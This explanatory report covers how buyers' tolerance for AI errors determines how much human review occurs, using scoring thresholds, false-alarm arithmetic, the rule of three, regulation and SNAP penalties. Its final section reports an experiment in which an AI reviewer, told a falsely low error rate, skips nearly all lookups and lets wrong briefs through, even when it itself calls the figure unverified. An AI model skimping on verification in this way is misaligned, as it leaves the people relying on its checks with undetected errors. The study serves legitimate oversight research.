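# How Buyers' Tolerance for AI Errors Determines How Much Human Review Takes Place

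## Error tolerance, review thresholds and the errors that get through

Businesses, hospitals and public bodies use AI systems to translate text, write software, read scans and handle prescriptions, and some of what those systems produce is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines human oversight as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Oversight takes time, so the organisation or person that deploys the system (the buyer, or deployer) has to decide how much of the output a person will check and how many errors are acceptable in the rest. These two decisions depend closely on each other.

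A hypothetical company produces 10,000 AI outputs a month, of which 200, or 2%, are wrong. Software scores each output on how likely it is to be right. A human reviewer reads the 2,000 lowest-scoring outputs and catches 70% of the errors in them. The other 8,000 go into use without review.

If the score predicts errors no better than chance, the reviewed fifth of the outputs contains 40 of the 200 errors. The reviewer catches 28 of them and misses 12. The other 160 are in outputs that nobody read, so 172 errors get through.

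If the score is good, most of the errors sit in the reviewed fifth. Say it holds 80% of them, or 160. The same reviewer, reading the same number of outputs, now catches 112 and misses 48. The unread outputs hold another 40, so 88 get through. In general, with E errors in total, a share s of them in the reviewed outputs, and a reviewer who catches a share d of the errors they see:

errors that get through = E × (1 − s × d)

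In this example, 60 errors would remain even if the score were perfect (s = 1) or a paid reviewer read all 10,000 outputs and caught the same 70% of errors.

The *error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, here 2%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) defines an error as anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure or a fabricated citation. *Severity* is how much damage an error does. The error rate doesn't measure severity, so it is 2% whether 10,000 outputs contain 200 misplaced commas or 200 wrong drug doses.

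*Error tolerance* is the rate of wrong outputs that the buyer accepts. Some buyers write it down, while others show it only by how much they leave unread. The company above has accepted whatever errors are in its 8,000 unread outputs, even if nobody there has ever thought of a number. The *review threshold* is the score or rule that determines whether an output goes to a human or is used unchecked. The *detection rate*, also called sensitivity, is the share of errors that a reviewer or an automated check catches. An *escaped error* is an error still present when somebody uses the output.

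### How well a score can find the errors

The gap between 172 escaped errors and 88 comes entirely from the score, so the quality of such scores matters. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, measured it on 1,953 answers that language models gave to benchmark questions. The models' own stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.61. A small separate model that the researchers trained to predict whether an answer is right had an AUROC of 0.86.

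On a set of quantitative questions, the lowest-scoring half of the answers contained 83% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This strong result probably does not carry over to output with a 2% error rate, because the questions were very hard and 56% of the answers were wrong. The same scorer did worse on the easier benchmarks, where errors were scarcer, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.91 on benchmarks of medium difficulty.

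*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, gives the usual threshold rule, which is to trust an output if its score is at or above the threshold and send it to a person otherwise. The buyer's choice of threshold determines how much people read. On 1,006 medical and scientific answers, Hayes and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.5 let 59% through without review, and 19.3% of those were wrong. A threshold of 0.9 let only 27% through, and 4.1% of those were wrong. To reduce errors among the unread answers from about one in five to one in 25, a buyer needs people to read nearly three quarters of all answers instead of about 40%.

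Those figures stop at the reviewer's desk. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, put the reviewer into the calculation:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of outputs used without review, a is the accuracy of those outputs, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. The researchers ran 16 AI agents on 750 clinical-audit cases. For example, an agent might have to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers used each agent's stated confidence as the score.

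Without human review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, with a margin for statistical error, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did. At a target of 85%, all 16 systems needed review of more than 90% of cases. A buyer of either of these two agents who tolerates 15% errors instead of 24% therefore has to review nearly all of the work instead of about a third.

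Some of that steep rise comes from an assumption. Chatrath and colleagues set h at 0.9 without measuring any reviewers, and with reviewers who are right 90% of the time, no policy in the study could get above 90%. The confidence scores were also coarse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels across all its cases, so there were few possible thresholds, and meeting even the 76% target required reviewing everything.

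### Why most alarms are false when problems are rare

Many automated checks flag outputs rather than rank them, for example by marking a drug order as possibly dangerous or code as possibly containing a bug. A *false alarm* is a flag on something that is fine. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flags that point to a real problem. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, define it for medical tests as the proportion of patients with positive results who are correctly diagnosed. They warn that it cannot be determined from a test's sensitivity and specificity (the share of sound cases that the test leaves alone). It also depends on how common the problem is.

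Suppose a detector flags 90% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. Its results for 10,000 outputs at three error rates are below.

| Error rate | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

The detector is the same in every row. As errors become rarer, the number of sound outputs hardly changes, so false alarms stay near 500 while correct alarms fall from 1,800 to 9. When errors are rare, the positive predictive value is approximately the error rate times the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 18 here, so an error rate of 0.1% gives a positive predictive value of about 1.8%.

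The same arithmetic applies to real detectors. *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* describes a model that detects a blood cancer with 88.5% sensitivity and 93.9% specificity. Nearly half the patients in its data had the disease, and 93% of the model's positive results were correct. That share is projected to fall to 43% in a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, and to 13% in a population where 1% do.

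A weaker detector does much worse. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* looked at tools meant to spot AI-generated western blots, a common type of laboratory image. If one image in ten were fake, fewer than one in five of the best tool's flags would be right, and if one in 200 were fake, only about one in 100 flags would be right.

In the bottom row of the table, a reviewer has to open about 57 flags to find one real error. People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), so the 70% detection rate in the opening example may be too high. The buyer can set the detector to flag less, but then it misses more real errors.

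### Where review can sit

A person can check each AI output before anyone uses it, or check all or a sample of the outputs afterwards. A shop that publishes AI-written product descriptions could have an editor approve each one before publication, read all of them the next morning, or read fifty a week.

Only review before use can stop an error from having any effect, but the work has to wait for the reviewer. Reading every item after use takes about as much labour but removes the wait. It suits errors that someone can still correct, such as a bad description, but does little for a payment that has already left the account. Sampling takes little labour but leaves nearly all errors uncorrected. If the company in the opening example reviews a random 300 of its 10,000 outputs, the sample will contain about six errors, of which the reviewer will catch about four.

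*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses related terms. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving each decision is the strongest control but the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Reviewing overall performance can handle high volume but detects harm to individuals late. The paper recommends combining the three according to the stakes and reserving case-by-case approval for decisions above a certain value or decisions that affect vulnerable people.

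Reviewing a sample of outputs lets a buyer estimate the error rate, including the rate among outputs that no detector flagged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises buyers to sample both flagged and unflagged cases after deployment for this purpose. A buyer who reads only the flagged cases cannot know what errors the threshold lets through.

### What a clean sample proves

If reviewers check n outputs and find no errors, the system may still make some, but by the *rule of three* its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

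If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the p at which that chance is 5%.

Then n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 300 outputs without an error put the failure rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths and treating the procedure as if it carried no risk of death.

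Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much safety tests can show about an AI model's rate of harmful responses. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 test prompts, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the limit falls to 0.14%. A model that responds harmfully to one in every 1,000 prompts still has a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses in a 520-prompt test.

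The rule holds only if the checks are roughly independent, and they often are not. Test prompts tend to come in families built from one template, and a model that handles one member of a family well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur calculates that with ten prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, a sample carries about half as much information as the same number of independent prompts. The checked outputs also have to resemble the ones in real use, because finding no errors in easy cases doesn't put a limit on the failure rate for hard ones.

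When a person does the checking, "no failure" means only that the reviewer noticed none. If the reviewer catches 70% of errors, the limit of 3/n applies only to the errors they would catch, and the limit on all errors is 3/(0.7 × n). For 300 readings in which the reviewer found no errors, the limit on all errors is 1.4% instead of 1%.

Lijo uses the rule to work out how much a buyer must check before safely stopping. In one worked example, the break-even error rate, below which checking costs more than the errors it would prevent, is about 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below that, the buyer must check 352 drafts and find no errors in any of them.

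### Written oversight and real oversight

Laws and company policies describe what people can or must do to oversee AI, but they don't establish how much checking anyone does. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the EU AI Act requires that people be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own over-reliance on the system, and override or disregard its output. Commercial chatbot providers leave much of the oversight to users, advising them to check important information. The *real oversight regime* is the checking that happens in practice, which can be much less than the written policy describes.

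*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to do the job. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), an approval step that people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

Suppose the company in the opening example requires a human to review every low-scoring output, and gives the reviewer one eight-hour day a month to do it. The reviewer then has a little over 14 seconds for each of the 2,000 outputs. If the detection rate drops from 70% to 20% at that pace, the reviewer catches 32 of the 160 errors in those outputs, and 168 of the month's 200 errors get through even though the company has followed its policy. That is almost as many as when the score was useless and the reviewer was careful.

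*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that a policy specifying what percentage of cases to review is not workable unless it also states how many cases each person should expect to face. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* proposes minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions and explicit tests of whether reviewers have the power to do their job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the system, because rubber-stamping would show up there.

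Lijo's measure is the most direct. After the reviewer finishes, an independent auditor who doesn't know whether AI was involved examines the work and counts the remaining errors.

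## How buyers decide what error rate to accept

A buyer can base its error tolerance on human performance, a pre-launch test, a contract, a regulator's demands or a law that penalises errors. It can also start using a system without setting an acceptable error rate.

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how the radiology department at Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg Hospital in Copenhagen introduced software that grades knee osteoarthritis on X-rays. After almost a year of planning and a validation study in which the software got 13% of cases wrong, the department let it direct patients without immediate supervision by a clinician. Specialist staff still read all the X-rays later. The team asked how many errors it should accept only after the software misclassified the first patient.

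In February 2022 the team used an anonymous phone poll at a morning conference to ask colleagues how often radiologists and reporting radiographers may make mistakes. The next question was "How often may AI models make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis?" The 44 people in the analysis, who could include secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists, accepted an average of 11.3% errors from humans and 6.8% from AI.

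Respondents disagreed widely, with standard deviations of about nine percentage points on both questions. The researchers excluded a 45th respondent, who accepted 30% errors from humans and 80% from AI. Including this respondent would narrow the gap between the two averages from 4.5 points to about 3.3.

The software's 13% error rate was nearly twice what the staff said they would accept from AI. But human readers had made errors on 10–14% of similar knee X-rays in a research setting, so the software was about as accurate as the people it was helping. Whether its error rate was acceptable depended on which standard the hospital used.

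### What people say they would accept

A much larger survey found no consistent difference between the error rates people accept from algorithms and from human experts. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, surveyed 3,086 people in a representative sample of German households. For one question, respondents gave the largest number of insolvent people, out of 100, that the German credit agency Schufa could acceptably rate as solvent by mistake. For predictions about job applicants, reoffending and health behaviour, the researchers randomly assigned respondents to questions about either an algorithm or a human expert. The two groups accepted similar error rates.

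Those rates were also very low. For credit scoring, respondents on average wanted the system to catch 20 of every 21 defaulters while wrongly flagging no more than 58 of 979 people who would repay. By the researchers' simplified method, a system that accurate would have an AUROC of about 0.95. Landlords and lenders use Schufa's scores, although Schufa reports an AUROC of 0.81.

Surveys of clinicians often ask for a comparison instead of a percentage. Canagarajah, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology*, surveyed UK rheumatology staff and researchers between June 2025 and January 2026. They asked what performance would be acceptable from AI that predicts treatment outcomes, and 175 people answered:

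| Minimum acceptable performance | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Better than the best clinician | 20% |
| Equal to the best clinician | 22% |
| Better than the average clinician | 29% |
| Equal to the average clinician | 26% |
| Equal to the worst clinician | 3% |

In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), 71% of Australian dermatologists wanted AI to beat the average clinician, and 30.3% said its error rate must match that of the best dermatologist. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (2021) covered eye doctors, dermatologists and radiation specialists. In that survey, 80.1% wanted AI that supports diagnosis to beat the average clinician, and 64.1% wanted the same of AI that screens for disease. The two surveys covered different specialties and uses, so they don't show that clinicians have become more tolerant.

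Buyers can't turn these answers into an acceptable error rate until somebody measures how often clinicians make errors. Even then, the result depends on which human error rate they use for comparison. Lenskjold and colleagues cite human error rates of 3–6% for general X-rays, well below the 10–14% for knee osteoarthritis.

Some people have reasons for holding AI to a stricter standard than humans. Women in Sweden interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024) were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI. Most thought that humans naturally make mistakes but that healthcare technology should not. Two said that an AI's errors are systematic, while a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm. That seems to me a stronger point, and an average error rate does not capture the difference.

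Other patients cared less about who made the decision. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (2026), people with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding on further treatment. They cared most about the error rate and the presence of a second reader, and little about whether either reader was a human or an AI.

People also want more accuracy at work than at home. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) analysed answers from 170 people in four English-speaking countries, collected in September 2024. When asked how important accuracy was in their AI tools, 24.1% chose "extremely important" for work and 8.8% for personal life. The question used a five-point scale of importance, so the answers don't show what error rate anyone would accept.

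### Whether stated tolerance predicts behaviour

None of these surveys tracked how much AI output respondents checked. The indirect evidence suggests that the error rate people say they will accept is a poor predictor of how much they check.

*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026) reports interviews with staff before and after a British health service introduced software to prioritise chest X-rays. Beforehand, radiologists and radiographers expected too many false alarms but thought they would accept some, because they preferred false alarms to missed disease. Afterwards, they found the software too sensitive, and few considered that acceptable.

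In an experiment with money at stake, people reacted only weakly to errors they had seen. For *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth $0.50 if the tool succeeded.

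Someone who cared only about average earnings and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would bid up to $0.45 after seeing one failure and $0.25 after seeing five. The actual average bids were $0.27 and $0.21, so a fivefold increase in errors reduced bids by only six cents instead of 20. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so those who saw few failures may have bid low because they doubted their own instructions. The experiment also measured willingness to use AI, not willingness to check it.

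In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. Of those who answered a question about checking, about 75% said they checked AI output at least some of the time. That group could include someone who checks one answer in 50, so a buyer can't use the figure to estimate how many errors its staff will catch.

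### Acceptance tests and the cost of checking

A pilot lets the buyer set an error tolerance before relying on the system. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) argues that pilots in regulated firms often test the wrong things, and that an AI tool's value depends more on how much of its output a person must still check than on how often it is right.

Ahuja, an independent researcher, tested four AI models on six document tasks from financial services, such as extracting terms from fund documents and reconciling account balances. Each model did each task in three set-ups, for a total of 72 configurations. Ahuja ran each configuration three times, which produced 5,093 scored outputs.

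To pass the "demonstration bar", a configuration had to get everything right once, on one case. To pass the "production bar", it needed at least 99% accuracy over all cases and runs, the same answer each time, genuine citations, and confidence scores with an AUROC of at least 0.70, though Ahuja did not apply every criterion to every task. Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the demonstration bar and 32 the production bar.

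Ahuja then estimated how much output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors to 1%:

| Set-up | Accuracy | Output needing review | Stayed within 1% on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the task only | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 configurations |
| Also cites sources and states its confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also checks its own work | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

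The second set-up was slightly less accurate than the first but needed half as much review, because its confidence scores helped reviewers choose what to read. This supports the claim that accuracy alone doesn't determine the amount of review.

Ahuja's paper doesn't show that checking costs stop firms from deploying AI. Ahuja had no data from real firms and did not measure any human reviewers. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which were cleaner than real ones. The other two used real fund filings, and none of the 24 configurations tested on them passed the production bar. Of the 25 configurations that passed the demonstration bar but failed the production bar, 22 failed on accuracy. Ahuja acknowledges that it would be wrong to say accuracy is not the dominant constraint.

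The 100% figure also depends on Ahuja's assumption that reviewers have no basis for skipping anything if the tool doesn't state its confidence. By that rule, a person would have to review every field extracted from the fund documents, even though all the models got every field right. A buyer could instead sample the output or train a separate model to predict errors, as Hayes and colleagues did.

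An acceptance test also needs a correct answer key. Ahuja found that the study's answer key was wrong for one case. Two models had lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because its answer contained the same mistake as the key. The automated checks did not catch the error, but Ahuja noticed it because the result looked implausible.

A buyer can also set tolerances that determine how much checking happens after launch. *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial* (2025) is the protocol for a trial of a chatbot that helps patients prepare for a colonoscopy. Clinicians are to review a random 10% of conversations each week, with different limits for errors of different severity:

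- A single critical error, meaning advice that could directly cause physical harm, suspends the affected part of the chatbot.
- If at least 1% of the conversations reviewed over two weeks contain a major error, such as laxative timing that is wrong by more than six hours, the team corrects the chatbot and increases the review to 25%.
- If more than 5% contain a minor error in two consecutive reviews, the team refines the wording and monitors it more closely.

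If clinicians review 100 conversations or fewer in two weeks, one major error is enough to reach the 1% limit. But if they review 100 and find no major errors, they can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 3%, by the rule of three.

Utah uses gates of this kind for AI prescription renewals, based on how often doctors agree with the system. Contracts can serve the same purpose, as service-level agreements do in translation, and an insurer could make an error limit a condition of cover.

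### What regulators ask buyers to document

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations to have a test plan that states the AI's target accuracy, the acceptable tolerance, the sampling method and the sample size. *Human review*, part of the ICO's toolkit for auditing AI systems, also calls for a log of each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons, and a manageable caseload for reviewers. As an option, the ICO suggests "mystery shopping", which means deliberately giving reviewers misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

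The ICO doesn't say what the tolerance should be. A company that documents a 20% tolerance and keeps its error rate below that would meet this part of the guidance, although it might break other rules.

The EU AI Act sets separate oversight duties for companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, and companies that deploy them. Article 14 mainly requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, with safeguards that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. For some biometric identification systems, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

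Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Neither article sets a maximum error rate or the share of outputs a person must review.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If that postponement covers a buyer's system, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind the buyer in December 2026. The Act's bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025.

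### A legal penalty on errors

The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food, shows what can happen when a law sets an acceptable error rate. State agencies decide who qualifies and how much each household receives, and mistakes by applicants and caseworkers lead to wrong payments. AI could be used to find those mistakes.

The *payment error rate* is the total of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid. Auditors estimate it from a sample of cases and ignore small discrepancies, up to $58 in fiscal year 2026. The federal government has always paid the full cost of benefits, but a 2025 law will make states with high error rates pay a share. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026) sets out the bands:

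| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
| --- | --- |
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

For a state that issues $1 billion in benefits, reducing the error rate from 6.1% to 5.9% would save $50 million, while reducing it from 7.9% to 6.1% would save nothing. States with an error rate of at least 13.33% in fiscal 2025 or 2026 are exempt for one or two years, so a state could initially be better off at 13.4% than at 13.2%.

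Payments are due to start in October 2027. Higham (2026) reports in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* that the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees unveiled a bill on 6 December that would postpone the payments to fiscal 2030, but Congress has not passed it.

Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, calculate that a typical 95% confidence interval for a state's error rate is about 4.4 percentage points wide, more than twice the width of the policy's middle error-rate bands. With a typical standard error of 1.1 points, a state would need a true error rate of about 4.2% to have a 95% chance of measuring below 6%. A cautious state therefore has to aim for a much lower error rate than the law requires.

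The payment error rate also leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) argues that states are focusing on payment errors at the expense of access, and notes that Arizona's caseload halved between January 2025 and February 2026. The 2025 law also tightened eligibility, so the penalty may explain only part of that fall. AEI's *Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach* (2026) defends the penalty, arguing that states can correct many errors and now have a financial reason to do so.

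To reduce SNAP payment errors, a state can have an experienced reviewer check cases before it pays. States can't check every case, and how they choose cases varies widely. Some sample at random, while others pick cases with certain features, according to U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?* *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used federal audit records to simulate three ways of choosing: a statistical model ranks cases by risk, an AI system flags specific discrepancies in the documents, or reviewers use both.

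Of the 27 jurisdictions that started with error rates at or above 6%, risk scores alone brought 25 below 6%, AI flags alone brought 19, and the combination brought 26. The combination fell short only in the District of Columbia, where it removed 55% of errors by value and needed to remove 57%. In the 25 jurisdictions where both risk scores alone and the combination worked, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

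The AI in the simulation was hypothetical. Chohlas-Wood took known errors from the audit records and assumed that AI could detect those visible in a case file, such as a wrongly entered wage, but not income that an applicant never reported. The main assumptions were:

- The AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and 80% of its flags are real.
- Checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time.
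- Without a flag, checking one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.
- Review costs the state $30 an hour after federal reimbursement. This leaves out the cost of building the AI system and the time that caseworkers spend correcting errors.

On these figures, each corrected error takes about 7.8 minutes of flag checking (5 / (0.8 × 0.8)), which costs the state about $4. Review generally cost far less than even the smallest penalty.

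The combination stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, but its advantage often shrank. Risk scores alone cost 2.8 times as much as the combination if ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, and 4.2 times as much if each flag takes ten minutes to check. The results for AI alone ranged from 14 jurisdictions to all 27, depending on which errors it could detect.

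Chohlas-Wood did not separately vary the share of flags that point to real errors. If that share were 40% instead of 80%, each corrected error would take about 15.6 minutes of flag checking, twice as long. The simulation's starting error rates were generally lower than the official ones, and its 6% target left no margin for sampling error, so real states would probably need more review than it suggests.

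## When checking AI output is worth its cost

In the SNAP simulation, correcting an error cost far less than the penalty for leaving it, so review was easy to justify. The gap is smaller for many buyers, because checking can take a lot of work. Lijo cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, on which experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it. Even if an AI produced every draft instantly, experts who reviewed them all could work at most 3.7 times as fast as before.

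### The break-even error rate

Lijo works out when checking pays by considering a single draft. The draft contains an error with probability q, and a reviewer spends V minutes looking for it. If there is an error, finding it takes k minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

detection rate = 1 − e^(−V/k)

This formula comes from search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. It describes someone who searches steadily with no information about where the target is. With k = 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen.

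An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. An error that gets through costs somebody c minutes later on, and c is larger than R. The expected cost of checking the draft and dealing with any error, in minutes, is:

V + q × [R × (1 − e^(−V/k)) + c × e^(−V/k)]

Each extra minute of checking adds a minute to this total, but it also brings a chance of finding the error, which saves c − R minutes. After V minutes, the expected saving from further checking, per minute spent, is:

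q × (c − R)/k × e^(−V/k)

The saving is greatest at the start, when V = 0, and then shrinks. If checking doesn't pay at the start, it never will. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if q × (c − R)/k is greater than 1, which means:

q > q†, where q† = k/(c − R)

This threshold, q†, is the error rate at which checking saves as much time as it takes. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, while a missed error wastes 600. Then q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 2% of drafts are wrong, checking initially saves 2.4 minutes for every minute spent. If 0.5% are wrong, it saves only 0.6 minutes, so checking is not worthwhile.

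A buyer has to estimate q before using this rule. In this example, that takes the 352 clean audits mentioned earlier, or about 500 if auditors catch only 70% of errors. The estimate applies only to the system and kind of work the buyer audited. Chatrath and colleagues say that a buyer who materially changes the agent, its tools or the mix of cases should repeat the whole evaluation.

### Why a better AI can let through as many errors

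Above the break-even rate, the reviewer should continue until another minute of checking saves exactly one minute. Setting the saving equal to 1 gives the best checking time:

V* = k × ln(q/q†)

The chance that the draft still contains an error at that point is q × e^(−V*/k), which equals q† whatever the value of q. For the example above, the results are:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors caught | Wrong drafts that get through, per 10,000 |
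| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 85 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 50 |

A buyer who replaces an AI that is wrong 30% of the time with one that is wrong 1% of the time saves 17 minutes of checking per draft, but just as many wrong drafts get through. Reviewers stop when the remaining risk is too small to justify another minute of checking. That level of risk depends on how hard errors are to find and how much they cost. A better AI changes neither, so reviewers start closer to the stopping point but stop at the same level of risk. Fewer wrong drafts get through only when the AI's error rate drops below q†, the point below which nobody checks.

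Making errors easier to find reduces the number that get through. If the AI cites its sources and this cuts the average time to find an error from five minutes to one, q† falls to 0.17%, and 17 wrong drafts per 10,000 get through instead of 85. The best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 4.1 for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, but rises from 0.8 minutes to 1.8 for one that is wrong only 1% of the time, because checking is now a better use of time.

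The value of c matters too, and it may be smaller for the reviewer than for the company. If an escaped error takes 600 minutes of the company's time but only 60 of the reviewer's, the reviewer's break-even rate is 5/50, or 10%, while the company's is 0.85%. A reviewer who considers only their own time therefore won't check an AI that is wrong 8% of the time, even though that is well above the company's break-even rate.

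*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest. Workers decide whether to give a task to AI and how hard to check the result, weighing their own effort against their own rewards. In the model, small differences in workers' ability to spot errors lead to abrupt switches between doing the task by hand, using AI with checks and using AI without checks. Some workers check less than their employer would like, even though they are rational and know how good the AI is. With some of these workers, a more accurate AI makes the employer worse off.

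### What the result depends on

Lijo's result that escaped errors stay constant requires assuming that each draft contains at most one error that matters, that reviewers know the AI's error rate, and that every repair works. It also requires assuming that reviewers never mistake a correct figure for a wrong one, and that they check for a length of time set in advance, even if they find an error sooner.

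Relaxing the last assumption changes the result slightly. If reviewers stop at the first error they find, the share of drafts that go out wrong rises as the AI improves, from 0.60% when its error rate is 30% to 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%. With other detection formulas, the escape rate also changes as the AI improves, and the checking time no longer follows the simple logarithmic rule.

A more important exception is work that a reviewer can check completely. A reviewer who can compare every figure in a short table with its source may catch every error, whereas the detection formula never reaches 100% and so always leaves some risk. If the reviewer can catch everything, no errors get through as long as a full check is worth its cost.

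Lijo's result about overconfidence holds for any detection formula. A reviewer who overestimates the AI's reliability never checks for longer, or lets fewer errors through, than one who knows the true error rate. In the worked example, with a true error rate above 8.5%, a reviewer who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors that escape leave the company with a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. Believing the rate is ten times its true value loses only about seven minutes, so trusting the AI too little is safer than trusting it too much.

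### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked one-page briefs, written by the smaller model Claude Haiku 5.5, that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one line at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Lijo told the reviewer to count each lookup as three minutes lost and each error that got through as ten hours lost. A full check therefore took 27 minutes, and was worth doing if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong (27/600).

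When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but nearly always checked either everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate, it looked up nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above, it did so in all of them. Lijo's formula instead predicts a gradual increase.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30%. When the instructions gave the true rate, every review included at least one lookup and no wrong figures got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief on average, and 29 of the 40 reviews included none. Nine of the 40 briefs, or 22.5%, went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work.

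In all of these misses, the reviewer never looked at a line that would have exposed the error. A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the figure unverified but checked nothing, and 17.5% of briefs still went out wrong.

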